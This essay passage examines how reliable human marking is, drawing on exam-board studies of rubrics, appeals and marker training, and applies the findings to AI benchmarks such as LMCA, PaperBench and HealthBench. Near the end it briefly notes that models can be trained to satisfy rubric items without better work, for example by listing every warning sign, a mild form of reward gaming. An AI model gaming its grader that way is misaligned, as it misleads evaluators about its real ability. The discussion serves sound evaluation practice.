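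Nobody re-marked a student's whole exam, so the method has to assume that errors on different questions are independent, which is reasonable when different examiners mark them. It also assumes that the seeds are about as hard to mark as ordinary answers. Rhead and colleagues admit that a board could very easily improve its figures by choosing only straightforward seeds, and an AI company that picked its own check items would have the same temptation. Where students could choose between questions, the researchers pooled those questions. In one exam paper, examiners marked one optional question 2.5 marks too harshly on average and the other 1.2 marks too generously, so a student's choice of question made an average difference of almost four marks.

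AI evaluations also have grade boundaries. METR's "borderline above the bar" is a grade, and whether a second panel would award it depends on how wide the borderline band is compared with how large the panel's errors are. Splitting a scale into more bands makes a report look more precise, but a second marking is then less likely to give the same grade.

### Are the other grades wrong?

Dennis Sherwood, who wrote the HEPI article, weighted the figures for 14 subjects by the number of students, got an average of about 75%, and concluded that one grade in four is wrong. Ofqual objected in its *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) that two different grades can both be sound estimates of what a student can do. Mary Curnock Cook, a HEPI trustee who had been a director at an earlier exams regulator, sided with Ofqual in *How reliable are exam grades?* and called Sherwood's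 claim "a gross misrepresentation of reality".

Curnock Cook's main evidence is that few grades change after a complaint. Of 846,885 AS and A-level grades in one year, 9,910 changed, or just over 1%, and Curnock Cook argues that schools would protest if a quarter were wrong. But Times Higher Education's *Exam results aren’t accurate enough to guarantee fair HE admissions* notes that a legitimate difference of academic opinion has not been a ground for appeal since 2016. The 1% therefore counts errors that someone reported and a reviewer accepted, and does not measure how often a second examiner would have given a different grade.

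The complaints figures are equally weak evidence that grades are often wrong. Sherwood (2025) reports in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors* that schools challenged 4.6% of grades in summer 2025 and that 24.1% of those challenges succeeded. Sherwood asks how many errors remain in the grades that nobody challenged. There must be some, but schools tend to challenge grades that look odd or that fell just short of a boundary, so the error rate among unchallenged grades is probably much lower.

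Ofqual is more convincing on whether the original marks were "wrong". Ofqual (2014) had already noted that when a student moved up a grade on appeal, the average change was only one or two marks, which was within the tolerance for the original marking, so the first mark was no more wrong than the second. But Sherwood makes a stronger case about what this means for students. In a reply to Curnock Cook, Sherwood imagines an English script that could legitimately get 35, 36 or 37 when a grade 4 starts at 36. A student who gets a 3 has to take the exam again, and knowing that the 3 was legitimate doesn't help them much. Some students gain from the same luck, as Tes observed, but that doesn't make the results more dependable.

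The 75% figure is the chance that ordinary marking produces the definitive grade, which the calculation treats as fixed. Two ordinary examiners would usually agree with each other less often than that, because each can separately depart from the definitive grade.

### How markers limit a benchmark

Some benchmarks score an AI model by how closely its judgements match those of human markers. Even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score, because it would not reproduce the markers' errors. If the score is a correlation, the highest a perfect judge could get is the square root of the reliability of the human marks. In the example with variances of 4, 1 and 3, that limit would be 0.71 with marks from one marker and 0.82 with the average of two markers.

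LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, is a benchmark of this kind. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected short texts that defend a position in philosophy, politics or AI safety, together with critiques of them. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, but the researchers thought that experts could agree on whether a particular objection to it is any good. They rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

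- **Centrality:** how much the position depends on the claims under attack
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims
- **Correctness:** how much of what it states is true
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing to the argument
- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one objection
- **Overall:** how good it is, starting from strength multiplied by centrality

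Often the raters agree closely. One text is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique was that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, since reporting someone's moral belief is not itself a moral claim. Scores varied much more for a critique of forced ethnic mixing in housing on the grounds that people have a right to choose where they live. Four raters gave it between 0.13 and 0.70, partly because they disagreed about whether the original text had already allowed for that objection.

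To test the ratings, four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Almost all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Most had come from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs, as with examiners in biology and English. Cooper and colleagues also found that ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 were the hardest to settle, and that sometimes they could find no concrete reason for a gap. The finding about middle ratings supports the physics instructors' experience with half-right answers better than the ICC of 0.28 does, because it doesn't depend on the range of scores in a group.

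By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports a model's score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that a model with the best possible judgement would score roughly 85. They say they based this on agreement between the experts, but do not set out the calculation.

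If 0.85 is the ceiling for a perfect judge, the reliability of the ratings is about 0.72. If it is the correlation between two experts, the reliability is 0.85 and a perfect judge could reach 0.92. The wording fits the first reading better. The 2025 paper doesn't settle which is right, because it reports agreement as an average gap between ratings instead of a correlation. In that paper, Emery Cooper's first ratings of the 52 critiques differed from the group's final average by an average of 0.123. After she had rechecked most of them, before any discussion, the gap was 0.077, so a benchmark built on the rechecked ratings would have a noticeably higher ceiling than one built on the originals. Both gaps may understate the disagreement, since Cooper's own ratings count towards the final average and the group had spent hours talking to one another.

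A ceiling estimated from the 52 critiques applies to the rest only if they are similar in range and difficulty. The researchers chose some critiques because the best AI judges disagreed about them, and many others are plainly weak. A different mixture would give a different correlation with the same raters, just as a different set of students changed the ICC in physics.

A model could score above 85 without being a better judge of arguments if it shared Emery Cooper's personal tastes or learned them from examples. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, and more than half of the critiques have no second rating, so her tastes are part of the answer key. This will matter more as models improve. Cooper and colleagues expect scores on LMCA to start levelling off around the summer of 2027. From then on, new ratings from experts who had no part in the original ones will be needed to tell whether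 a model with a higher score is judging arguments better or just imitating Cooper more closely.

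## Writing a rubric and revising it once answers arrive

An evaluator can use a good rubric to settle some disputes before marking starts, such as whether a chatbot must remind its users that it is an AI. Other disputes appear only once there are answers to mark, so exam boards continue to allow changes to the rubric for a while after students have sat the exam.

Suppose an AI model has to design a study of whether a reading app helps children to read, and specialists mark the design out of 10. A points-based rubric lists what earns marks, which might be 3 for choosing at random which schools get the app, 3 for a reading test unconnected with the app, 2 for including enough pupils and 2 for a plan to deal with pupils who move away. A levels-based rubric, the usual kind for essays, might give 7 or 8 marks for "a fair comparison with minor gaps", and the marker picks the level that fits best.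 With a holistic rubric, the marker judges the design as a whole and decides how much each quality counts. The last two can overlap. *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features on marking* (Child, Munro and Benton, 2015) distinguishes holistic levels from analytic ones, which describe each quality separately.

The choice between points and levels matters most for answers nobody expected. A design that achieves a fair comparison without choosing schools at random gets 0 out of 3 on the first item of the points-based rubric. Markers who use levels can reward it straight away, but they may disagree about whether the comparison is fair.

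### Which rubrics markers agree on

*Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2008) compared rubrics using marks from 38 exam papers that two Cambridge exam boards set in 2006, in subjects from maths to English literature. Team leaders had re-marked some of each examiner's scripts as a routine check, which gave more than 114,000 pairs of marks. Bramley calculated how often the two marks were identical for each of 1,012 questions or parts of questions, then looked for features of the rubrics that went with high or low agreement.

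Agreement was highest on what Bramley calls objective questions, where the rubric gives the only acceptable answer, such as a number or a single word. Points-based questions leave more room for different wording, and agreement on them was lower:

| Marks available | Objective | Points-based |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| 5 | | 85.7% |
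| 6 | | 85.0% |

Agreement falls about as much as it would if every mark were a separate decision with the same small chance of disagreement. If examiners agree on 96.7% of one-mark questions, they should agree on 0.967⁴, or 87%, of four-mark questions, and the actual figure was 89.7%. By the same arithmetic, two markers using a 40-point rubric would agree on every point only about a quarter of the time, though their totals would usually differ by no more than a mark or two. Splitting a large judgement into small ones therefore leads to more disagreements, but each has less effect on the total.

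Agreement also fell when the rubric listed more creditable points than there were marks. One 3-mark geography question asked why Botswana has a higher death rate than the USA, and its rubric listed eight acceptable reasons, including better diet and a healthier lifestyle. An examiner has to compare each sentence in an answer with eight reasons instead of three, and decide whether a sentence about healthy eating earns one mark or two.

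Bramley reports that agreement between markers was about 4 percentage points lower on one-mark and two-mark questions with spare points than on those without, and the gap was wider on larger questions. Part of the gap arose because many of the questions without spare points were objective. Bramley's statistical model separates the two effects. For points-based questions, it implies that spare points lower agreement by about 1.5 percentage points when a question is worth one mark, 2.4 when it is worth two and 5.5 when it is worth five.

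An evaluator could raise agreement by deleting the spare points, but Bramley warns that this can easily make the marks less valid. Suppose a question asks for two types of rock and has three correct answers. Asking for two types "other than igneous" removes the spare answer, but a student who knows only igneous and one other type then loses a mark. The loss would be greater for open-ended AI work, because a rubric that accepted only three explanations for an odd experimental result would be easy to apply but would give no marks to a model that found a fourth.

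When rubrics included explanatory notes such as "also accept" or "only if", agreement was 2 or 3 points higher on most points-based questions but slightly lower on objective ones. Bramley suggests that examiners mark simple answers by quick matching, and that extra information interrupts them. Another possible explanation is that boards add notes to questions that have already caused trouble. Data from live exams can't rule this out, since nobody varied the rubrics on purpose.

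The evidence doesn't clearly favor points-based or levels-based marking, despite their reputations. For questions worth 5 to 9 marks, typical agreement was the same with both. Agreement was higher with levels on questions worth 10 or more, but only seven points-based questions were that large, and most of the levels-based ones came from a few subjects. Bramley also suspects that team leaders let small differences stand when they checked essays, which would make agreement look better than it was.

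Child and colleagues ran an experiment in which they changed the layout of the levels-based rubric for two GCSE English exam questions but kept the descriptions of the levels the same. They put key terms in bold, moved the guidance next to the levels it explained and fitted each set of levels on one page. Seventeen examiners marked the same 150 scripts, some with the original rubric and some with the new one. Reliability did not improve significantly on the first question. On the second it may have improved somewhat, partly because examiners with the new rubric used a wider range of marks. As with the physics exam, a wider range can raise reliability without reducing the typical error, although each grade then also covers more marks.

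### Near-complete and barely begun answers

Mathematical olympiads have their own tradition of awarding points, different from that of ordinary exams. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, explains how to write rubrics for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, where students write proofs marked out of 7. Each problem has a captain who writes the rubric and leads the graders. Chen tells captains to write the rubric for normal papers rather than try to foresee every bizarre answer. The captain should personally decide the scores of all the strange papers, to keep the scoring consistent.

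Most olympiad rubrics give 5 to 7 points to students who have essentially solved the problem and 0 to 2 to those who have not. Scores of 3 and 4 are mainly for cases where it is hard to tell. Chen wants a student's total to show roughly how many problems they solved. If partial credit is generous, a student who solved nothing can collect a few points on each of several problems and outscore someone who solved one completely.

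To keep the two groups apart, captains often don't simply add up the points for each part of a solution. When a problem has two halves, a student might earn 2 points for solving either half but 7 for solving both, which graders describe as "2 + 2 = 7". A student with several small observations often gets credit for only the best one. A nearly complete proof may also lose a point for omitting an easy step, even though a student who wrote only that step would not necessarily gain one.

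Rubrics list the steps that earn points separately for each route to a solution, and graders usually take the highest score from any one list. A 2021 problem was to find every whole number n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors. Its rubric covers two routes, each with steps worth 2 and 3 points and a complete proof worth 7. A student who reaches the 2-point step on one route and the 3-point step on the other gets 3, because combining the steps brings the student no closer to a proof. A correct answer without a proof gets 0.

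This would suit the reading-app study better than adding up the four items. A design with an unfair comparison can't answer the study's question, but adding up the items would still give it 7 out of 10 if it had a good reading test, plenty of pupils and a plan for those who move away. An evaluator could cap such designs at 2 or 3. But a cap hides progress. A model that goes from no useful ideas to nine-tenths of a proof may gain only 2 points. Someone who wants early warning of new abilities should therefore also report which steps each model completed.

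Chen advises captains to give a point for applying a theorem and drawing a conclusion, rather than for mentioning the theorem. This advice is also useful for grading AI work, because few AI-written designs would miss a mark for "mentions random assignment".

### Who may change the rubric, and until when

Exam boards write a draft rubric together with the question, then test it on real answers. In England they do this at a pre-standardisation meeting. Ofqual reports that the principal examiner, any assistants and some or all of the team leaders mark a selection of answers there and amend the rubric if necessary. The meeting usually takes a day when marking is on paper and two or three when it is on screen, because the group has to prepare more sample answers for on-screen marking, including seeds. The rubric is final before the other examiners train on it, although at Pearson, one of the boards,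 the principal examiner has up to 24 hours after standardisation to issue the final version.

In Washington State, a group of teachers has the final say on the short-answer questions in the school science test. *WCAS Field Test Rangefinding Work Group* (2023), from the state's education office (OSPI), describes how the group reviews answers from a field test, which tries out new questions. The group goes through three or four sets of answers a day. It approves the rubric, the anchor papers (sample answers that show what each score looks like), and notes explaining the sample answers' scores.

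In Ireland, the rubric stays a draft for longer. The State Examinations Commission runs the Leaving Certificate, which students take at the end of secondary school. According to an answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2015), the chief examiner and a team of advisers test the draft rubric on students' work for two days, and also consider comments from teachers and professional bodies. All the examiners then train with the draft and start marking. *How will the post-marking adjustment affect students' results?* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how each examiner first applies the draft to a random sample of scripts, and the chief examiner's team analyses the marks and the examiners' feedback. The team finalises the rubric only after this analysis, and full marking then begins.

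The longer trial gives the chief examiner far more answers to learn from, but an internal report by the commission found that it disrupts marking. According to The Irish Times' *Questions raised over State examinations marking process*, the report estimated that gathering and analysing the samples takes about five days. Examiners have to stop marking, then revisit scripts they have already marked. The only training they get on the revised rubric is a phone call from a supervisor, so their marking becomes less accurate, and some refuse to come back another year because of the disruption.

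The Irish commission also makes many of its changes to keep the share of each grade similar from year to year, rather than to credit good answers that the rubric missed. It can move marks away from the easy questions when too many students are getting high grades, or towards them when too few are. This changes how much each skill counts and can reverse the order of two students. An AI evaluator who adjusted a rubric in this way would erase any real improvement in the models from their scores. Fixing the rubric's faults is a separate job from keeping scores comparable between years, which the commission's own report recommended doing by transforming the marks after marking.

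When a board finds a fault in a rubric late, it has to decide which graded answers to regrade. In 2009 the Irish commission broadened the rubric for one part of a higher-level biology question during appeals. The part was worth at most 3 marks out of 400. The commission applied the new rubric to every student who had appealed, and 56 moved up a grade. It then looked for students who had not appealed but were within 3 marks of the next grade, since no one else could move up. According to Oireachtas (2009), 1,887 of the 20,101 candidates fell into this group, and 621 of them moved up. The revision changed the college offers of 44 students.

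More than nine in ten of the students who gained had not complained. AI models don't appeal against their marks, so if an evaluator improves a rubric halfway through and doesn't recheck the earlier outputs, those outputs will keep the wrong scores. Such revisions are not rare. Scoop (2005) reported that in New Zealand's 2005 school exams, markers re-marked some work in 16 of 335 standards, the separate units that students are assessed on, after the rubric changed or the leaders of the marking panels gave further advice.

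### Criteria drift

People who evaluate language models have the same problem. They need criteria to grade outputs, but they find out what their criteria are by grading outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They studied how nine people who worked with language models in industry used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and then looks for automatic checks that match those grades.

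As the participants graded, they added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues concluded that some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance. This small, qualitative study shows that criteria change, but it can't show how much they usually change or whether the later criteria are better. For example, a participant might relax a criterion because the model keeps failing it, and that change might be for the worse.

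Unlike rater drift, criteria drift can be useful if someone notices it, writes down the new rule and applies it to every output. If nobody notices, the evaluator marks early and late outputs by different standards. An evaluator who marks all of one model's outputs before starting on another's will mistake this change for a difference between the models. Shuffling the outputs prevents this. Hiding the models' names also matters, because anyone who revises a rubric after seeing the answers can unintentionally favour the model they prefer.

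### Rubrics for AI work

Some large AI evaluations have tried to avoid the problem by having experts write very detailed rubrics in advance. In PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. The rubrics divide each paper into smaller and smaller requirements until a judge can pass or fail each one, for a total of 8,316. At least one author of each paper helped to write its rubric. This works well for replication, because the paper already exists and its authors know what a successful copy contains. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers that Kirgis and colleagues used could not have written such detailed rubrics in advance for an agent free to choose its own approach.

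HealthBench (2025), the medical test on which physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, has a rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations. Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model's score is its total divided by the highest total possible. Negative points let physicians penalise a dangerous statement even when the rest of the answer is excellent. Such a penalty could have caught the summary with a dose ten times too high, if a physician had thought of that error or written a general criterion about wrong doses.

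*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest comparison between specific and general criteria. The study tested AI co-clinician, a Google system that talks to patients over video, against primary care doctors and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Ten junior doctors acted as patients in 20 scenarios and scored each consultation straight afterwards. They used a general form, rating qualities such as empathy and clarity from 1 to 5, and a separate rubric for each scenario, with items scored 0, 1 or 2. The back pain rubric, for example, required questions about fever, chills and injected drugs, which can point to a dangerous infection.

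Shah and colleagues developed the specific rubrics much as an exam board would. They tested the rubrics with a trained actor and removed items that were ambiguous or counted the same thing twice. The raters then scored the same consultations and discussed their differences, after which the researchers left the rubrics unchanged for the whole study. The researchers also separated essential safety steps from matters on which good doctors differ, such as the order of the questions. This helps to avoid penalising an unexpected but sound approach.

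For ten scenarios, a second actor repeated the consultations, and the researchers compared how the two actors' scores ranked the doctors and the two AI systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau ranged from 0.545 (triage) to 0.915 (total score) on the specific rubrics, and from −0.063 (responding to the patient's concerns) to 0.862 (asking about family history) on the general form.

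These ranges exaggerate the difference. The 0.915 is for a total of many items, which is steadier than any single rating. Without it, the middle value for the specific rubrics is 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the general form. The general items that did well also tended to be concrete, such as whether the doctor asked about family history, so concreteness may matter more than whether an item belongs to one scenario. The two actors also scored different conversations, so when they disagreed about clarity, the system may have been clearer in one conversation than in the other. Several markers would have to score the same recordings to measure the rubrics' reliability properly, and Shah and colleagues recommend using multiple reviewers in future.

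A stronger argument for the specific rubrics is that they caught failures the general form missed. On the general form, AI co-clinician scored 82% for its management plans, fairly close to the doctors' 90%. On the specific rubrics, it scored 69% for treatment steps, against the doctors' 88%, and 67% for spotting warning signs, against their 87%. In the depression scenario, it did not screen properly for self-harm. Most of the researchers work for Google, so they had no obvious reason to prefer the rubrics that made their own system look worse.

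Shah and colleagues note that research on medical students had favoured general ratings, which were more consistent from case to case and more valid. They suggest that these findings don't transfer to AI systems because AI systems differ from students. The doctors in the study spoke less fluently when they were less sure of a condition, so a general impression of them partly reflected their knowledge, but AI co-clinician stayed polished even when it left out important questions.

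Itemised rubrics still have two serious weaknesses. They give no credit for merit that their writers did not foresee, and developers can train models to satisfy the items without doing better work. A model rewarded for each warning sign it mentions may learn to list all of them for every patient. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did a mild version of this when they responded to criticism by adding caveats. Deducting points for irrelevant material helps a little, as does giving credit only when the model uses what it mentions.

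Keeping the rubric secret would help more. The Irish commission publishes its rubrics shortly after the results, and Chen's olympiad publishes them with the results, which is safe because next year's students will get new questions. PaperBench and HealthBench have also published their rubrics, but evaluators keep using the same questions, so a developer can train on the rubrics. An evaluator who keeps the rubric items private could also ask each marker for a separate overall judgement. If a design scores 3 out of 10 on the items but the marker considers it the best of the day, someone should check whether something is missing from the rubric.

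### One revision, step by step

Suppose two models have each written 15 designs for the reading-app study. The evaluator has removed the models' names and shuffled the designs. Both models received the same background papers, one of which mentions that the town council gave the app to some schools by lottery last year. The rubric writer overlooked this, and the first item in the rubric gives 3 marks for choosing at random which schools will get the app.

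The thirteenth design compares the schools that won last year's lottery with those that entered and lost. Chance separated the two groups, so the comparison is as fair as the one in the rubric, and it could produce results much sooner. But the design makes no new random choice, so it scores 0 out of 3 on the first item and 7 in total under the rubric. The marker should send it to the one person who may change the rubric rather than quietly award the 3 marks, because a colleague marking a similar design might give 0.

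That person drafts a rule that also gives 3 marks for using the lottery. The rule can only add marks, so seven of the twelve earlier designs, which already have full marks on this item, can stay as they are. The marker rereads the other five:

| Design | Groups compared | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lottery winners and losers | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | Lottery winners and all other schools | 5 | 5 |
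| 6 | Schools that bought the app and schools that did not | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | The same pupils before and after using the app | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | Lottery winners and losers | 4 | 7 |
| 13 | Lottery winners and losers | 7 | 10 |

Design 5 reveals a fault in the draft rule. The design uses the lottery, but it compares the winners with every other school in town, including those that never entered. Schools that enter may be keener on reading, so the comparison is unfair. The rubric's owner narrows the rule to comparisons between schools that won the lottery and schools that lost it, and designs 2, 11 and 13 each gain 3 marks.

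The owner then updates the definitive marks of the training answers and seeds to follow the new rule. If a seed that uses the lottery kept its old mark, a marker who followed the new rule would seem 3 marks too generous. Each mark also needs a note of the rubric version that produced it, in case the rubric changes again.

A rule that takes marks away requires the opposite search. Suppose a later design points out that pupils in neighbouring schools share the app with their friends, and the owner decides that random choice deserves only 2 marks unless the design deals with this sharing. The marker would have to reread every design that got full marks on the first item, including the three that have just gained them.

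## Standardisation meetings and marker training

Once the rubric is settled, markers still have to learn to apply it in the same way. Exam boards in England used to train them mainly at face-to-face meetings led by the principal examiner. Since the mid-2000s they have moved most of this training online, and examiners and researchers have argued about what was lost.

### From sample answers to permission to mark

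Suppose twelve housing lawyers are about to mark AI-written replies to tenants facing eviction. Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020) describes the steps an exam board would take them through.

Senior markers choose some sample replies, agree a definitive mark for each and write down their reasons. They do this because a rubric's wording can't fully convey a standard. "Clear advice" means little until a marker has seen one reply that earned the marks and another that just missed them. The samples should include awkward replies, since everyone will agree about the easy ones. Exam boards often have to hurry this step. Senior examiners typically have one or two days for all of it, according to *Online standardisation* (Morin, Holmes and Black, 2018).

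The lawyers then read the rubric and browse some replies without seeing any marks, so that they know what to expect and can raise questions early. If the rubric changes after this, they have to unlearn the old version, and one maths examiner told Morin and colleagues that this was difficult.

Next, each lawyer marks practice replies alone, then compares the results with the definitive marks. Exam boards usually set 5 to 10 practice answers per question. The lawyers have to decide their own marks first because markers who can see an existing mark tend to give one closer to it.

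The comparison covers reasons as well as marks. Suppose a reply names the wrong court form and the definitive mark is 6. A lawyer who misses the error but takes marks off for a blunt tone may also give it 6, and then mark the next reply wrongly. Ofqual therefore wants markers to read the explanation even when their mark was right. Morin and colleagues observed that some examiners opened it only when their mark was wrong. A team leader should also talk to each marker, ideally within 24 hours, while the marker still remembers why they gave each mark.

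Finally, each lawyer marks a fresh qualifying set and may start live marking if enough of their marks are within tolerance. This catches people who followed the explanations but can't apply them to a reply that nobody has explained. A geography examiner described a weaker version, in which examiners who fail can get the same answers back and pass by correcting their marks to match the feedback, which mostly tests whether they read it.

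Even a proper qualifying set lets some poor markers through, because it is short. One maths examiner was allowed to mark only one of ten answers wrongly. A marker who is out of tolerance on one answer in five would pass that test 38% of the time, or 61% of the time with a second attempt on new answers. A better marker, who is out of tolerance on one answer in twenty, would fail the first attempt 9% of the time. Boards therefore keep checking markers after live marking begins.

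### Does the meeting make marking more accurate?

*What makes marking reliable?* (Baird, Greatorex and Bell, 2004) reports two experiments with GCSE examiners in which neither sample answers nor meetings improved reliability. *'Tools for the trade'* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes the designs. In one experiment, English examiners received no sample scripts, scripts from the middle of each level in the rubric, or scripts that only just reached each level. The size of their errors did not differ significantly between the groups, but those given scripts from the middle of each level marked more harshly, perhaps because they were comparing borderline answers with solid ones. An evaluator who illustrates each score only with solid examples could make markers harsher without making them more accurate.

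The other experiment recruited 45 history examiners. Some attended a meeting at which the principal examiner decided how to interpret the rubric, some attended one that reached decisions by consensus, and the rest had no meeting. When they marked a second sample of scripts, the three groups were about equally reliable. However, the examiners had all marked a sister paper the previous summer, so they may have had little left to learn. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

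Greatorex and Bell compared the meeting with other kinds of training in an experiment published in 2008. *Thinking about making the right mark* (Suto, Greatorex and Nádas, 2009) describes the design and reanalyses the results. The 29 participants were experienced biology examiners who had not marked this AS-level paper before. They marked 23 scripts, had two training sessions and then marked another 23. Each of four groups received a different combination of a meeting, personal feedback from the senior examiner, and written explanations of the senior examiner's marks. The table gives the share of marks that exactly matched the senior examiner's.

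| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting, then personal feedback | 74% | 80% |
| Meeting, then written explanations | 74% | 79% |
| Written explanations, then personal feedback | 74% | 79% |
| Written explanations twice | 74% | 77% |

All four groups improved, and the differences between their gains were not significant. But every group received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from practice. The effect also varied greatly between questions, with agreement rising sharply on one and staying the same or falling on another. An evaluator can use the practice marks to find the parts of a rubric that cause disagreement and spend the training time on those.

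Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, better isolated the effect of the meeting. They recruited 24 psychology examiners, half of them new to examining, and randomly chose who would attend a meeting. Everyone marked practice answers, received the same written explanations and had a phone call with a team leader. On two-mark questions, the examiners who met came very slightly closer to the team leader's marks. On essays, the new examiners who did not attend improved more than those who did. Training made marking worse on one four-mark question, especially among new examiners who attended the meeting.

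Raikes and colleagues call the benefit of the meeting "variable, small and questionable". But the essays in their study were highly structured and factual, and discussion might help more with less structured ones. The examiners also improved on similar questions that the training had not covered. Raikes and colleagues conclude that the examiners had learned something transferable, but practice alone could explain the improvement.

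Beginners gain more from training. In another study that Suto and colleagues reanalysed, experienced examiners and graduates who had never taught or marked attended a five- to six-hour meeting. Maths and physics each had six experienced examiners and six graduates. In physics, the graduates' exact agreement with the principal examiner rose from 76% to 84%, while the experienced examiners' rose from 83% to 85%. In maths, the graduates went from 84% to 88% and the experienced examiners from 90% to 89%.

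Specialists who mark AI work for the first time know their subject well, but many have never had to apply someone else's rubric, so they would probably gain more than the experienced examiners did. The null results for meetings are therefore a poor reason to skip training, especially since the examiners who missed a meeting still had the rubric and sample answers to learn from.

### Online or face to face

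Many examiners disliked moving standardisation online. Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014) found strong concern about the change, particularly among those who marked extended answers. In a 2008 trial that Morin and colleagues summarise, more than 97% of examiners found online standardisation isolating, and two-thirds of those new to it felt they understood the rubric less deeply.

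By 2016 most examiners had come to accept remote standardisation. In a survey by Morin and colleagues, 70% of the 12,681 respondents rated their satisfaction with it at 7 or more out of 10. They liked choosing their own hours and not having to travel. But 52% saw never meeting their team leader as a disadvantage, and 48% missed discussing the rubric in depth.

Studies of marking accuracy give the complaints little support. Chamberlain and Taylor (2011), in *Online or face-to-face?*, randomly assigned 89 experienced examiners to online or face-to-face training and had them mark 30 GCSE history scripts beforehand and 30 afterwards. Both groups became more accurate and more consistent, by similar amounts. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (AlphaPlus, 2014), a review commissioned by Ofqual, describes an American study of essay marking in which marking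 quality did not differ significantly between the two forms of training, but face-to-face training took about three times as long.

Markers' opinions of their training are a poor guide to whether it worked. The history examiners rated meetings at 6.25 out of 7 for usefulness, although the experiment they had just taken part in found no benefit. AlphaPlus mentions a study in which the markers who improved disliked the training and those who did not improve liked it. Morin and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their survey can't show whether the satisfied examiners marked better.

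AlphaPlus suggests that standardisation meetings keep teachers engaged with marking and the exam system, and that this may justify the meetings better than any effect on reliability. An AI evaluator who will need the same few specialists again next year has a similar reason to bring them together.

The survey also found gaps in online training. After the practice answers, 44% of examiners got no personal feedback from their team leader, and 17% said they saw no written explanations of the practice marks. The experiments don't show that training works without feedback and explanations. The examiners who stayed at home in the experiment by Raikes and colleagues had both written explanations and a phone call.

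### When markers defer to the senior examiner

Markers can appear to agree in a meeting because some of them keep quiet. Morin and colleagues noticed this while discussing hard-to-mark answers with groups of examiners. Biology examiners were happy to explain why their mark differed from the principal examiner's, but English examiners were often reluctant to reveal a different mark unless it was very close to the principal's. The researchers think this is because English rubrics leave so much open that the principal's judgement has to serve as the standard.

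This evidence consists of the researchers' impressions of seven meetings. The examiners had nothing at stake, and no student would receive the marks they discussed. They might be even more guarded at a real standardisation meeting, where a senior examiner decides whether they can start marking.

Suppose the senior lawyer announces that a reply deserves 8. A junior colleague gave it 4 because she thinks the court form it recommends is out of date, but she says nothing. If she is mistaken about the form, nobody will correct her and the mistake will affect her live marking. If she is right, the definitive mark is wrong and all twelve markers will learn to overlook the error. Their accuracy scores will still look good, because those scores measure closeness to the definitive mark.

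For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that the history examiners were equally reliable after a meeting led by the principal and after one run by consensus. People who give in can agree with one another as closely as people who have been persuaded. Examiners from the principal-led meeting rated discussion less useful, at 4.0 out of 7 against 5.4 for the consensus group, but the groups were too small for this difference to mean much.

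An evaluator can reduce the risk by collecting every marker's score and written reasons before the meeting and showing the spread of scores without names. The group should hear the cases for the highest and lowest scores before the senior marker speaks. The senior marker can still make the final decision, but will know about the court form when making it.

### Calibrating the markers of AI work

AI researchers usually call this kind of training calibration, and they often leave out the qualifying test. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, two raters score the same ten responses separately and then discuss any scores that are at least 2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 3. The round is not graded, so the raters don't have to reach a set standard before the main marking begins.

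Some studies report agreement both before and after calibration. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), people rated AI-written summaries of opinions in two rounds. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.70 to 0.86. The researchers partly credit fuller guidelines, which gave the raters a common view of what information was important.

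The gain was smaller in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), in which two people gave yes-or-no verdicts on 120 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks. On one of the three criteria, they agreed only 65% of the time. They held a meeting the researchers had planned in advance, rewrote the guidelines and tried again, and agreement rose to 74.2%. But both answered "yes" so often that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement, and kappa was only 0.31 even after the meeting. The researchers settled the 80 disagreements that remained across all three criteria by going through the evidence.

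Agreement can also rise because markers remember what they decided about particular answers. To find out whether they have learned the rubric, the evaluator needs to test them on outputs that nobody has discussed.

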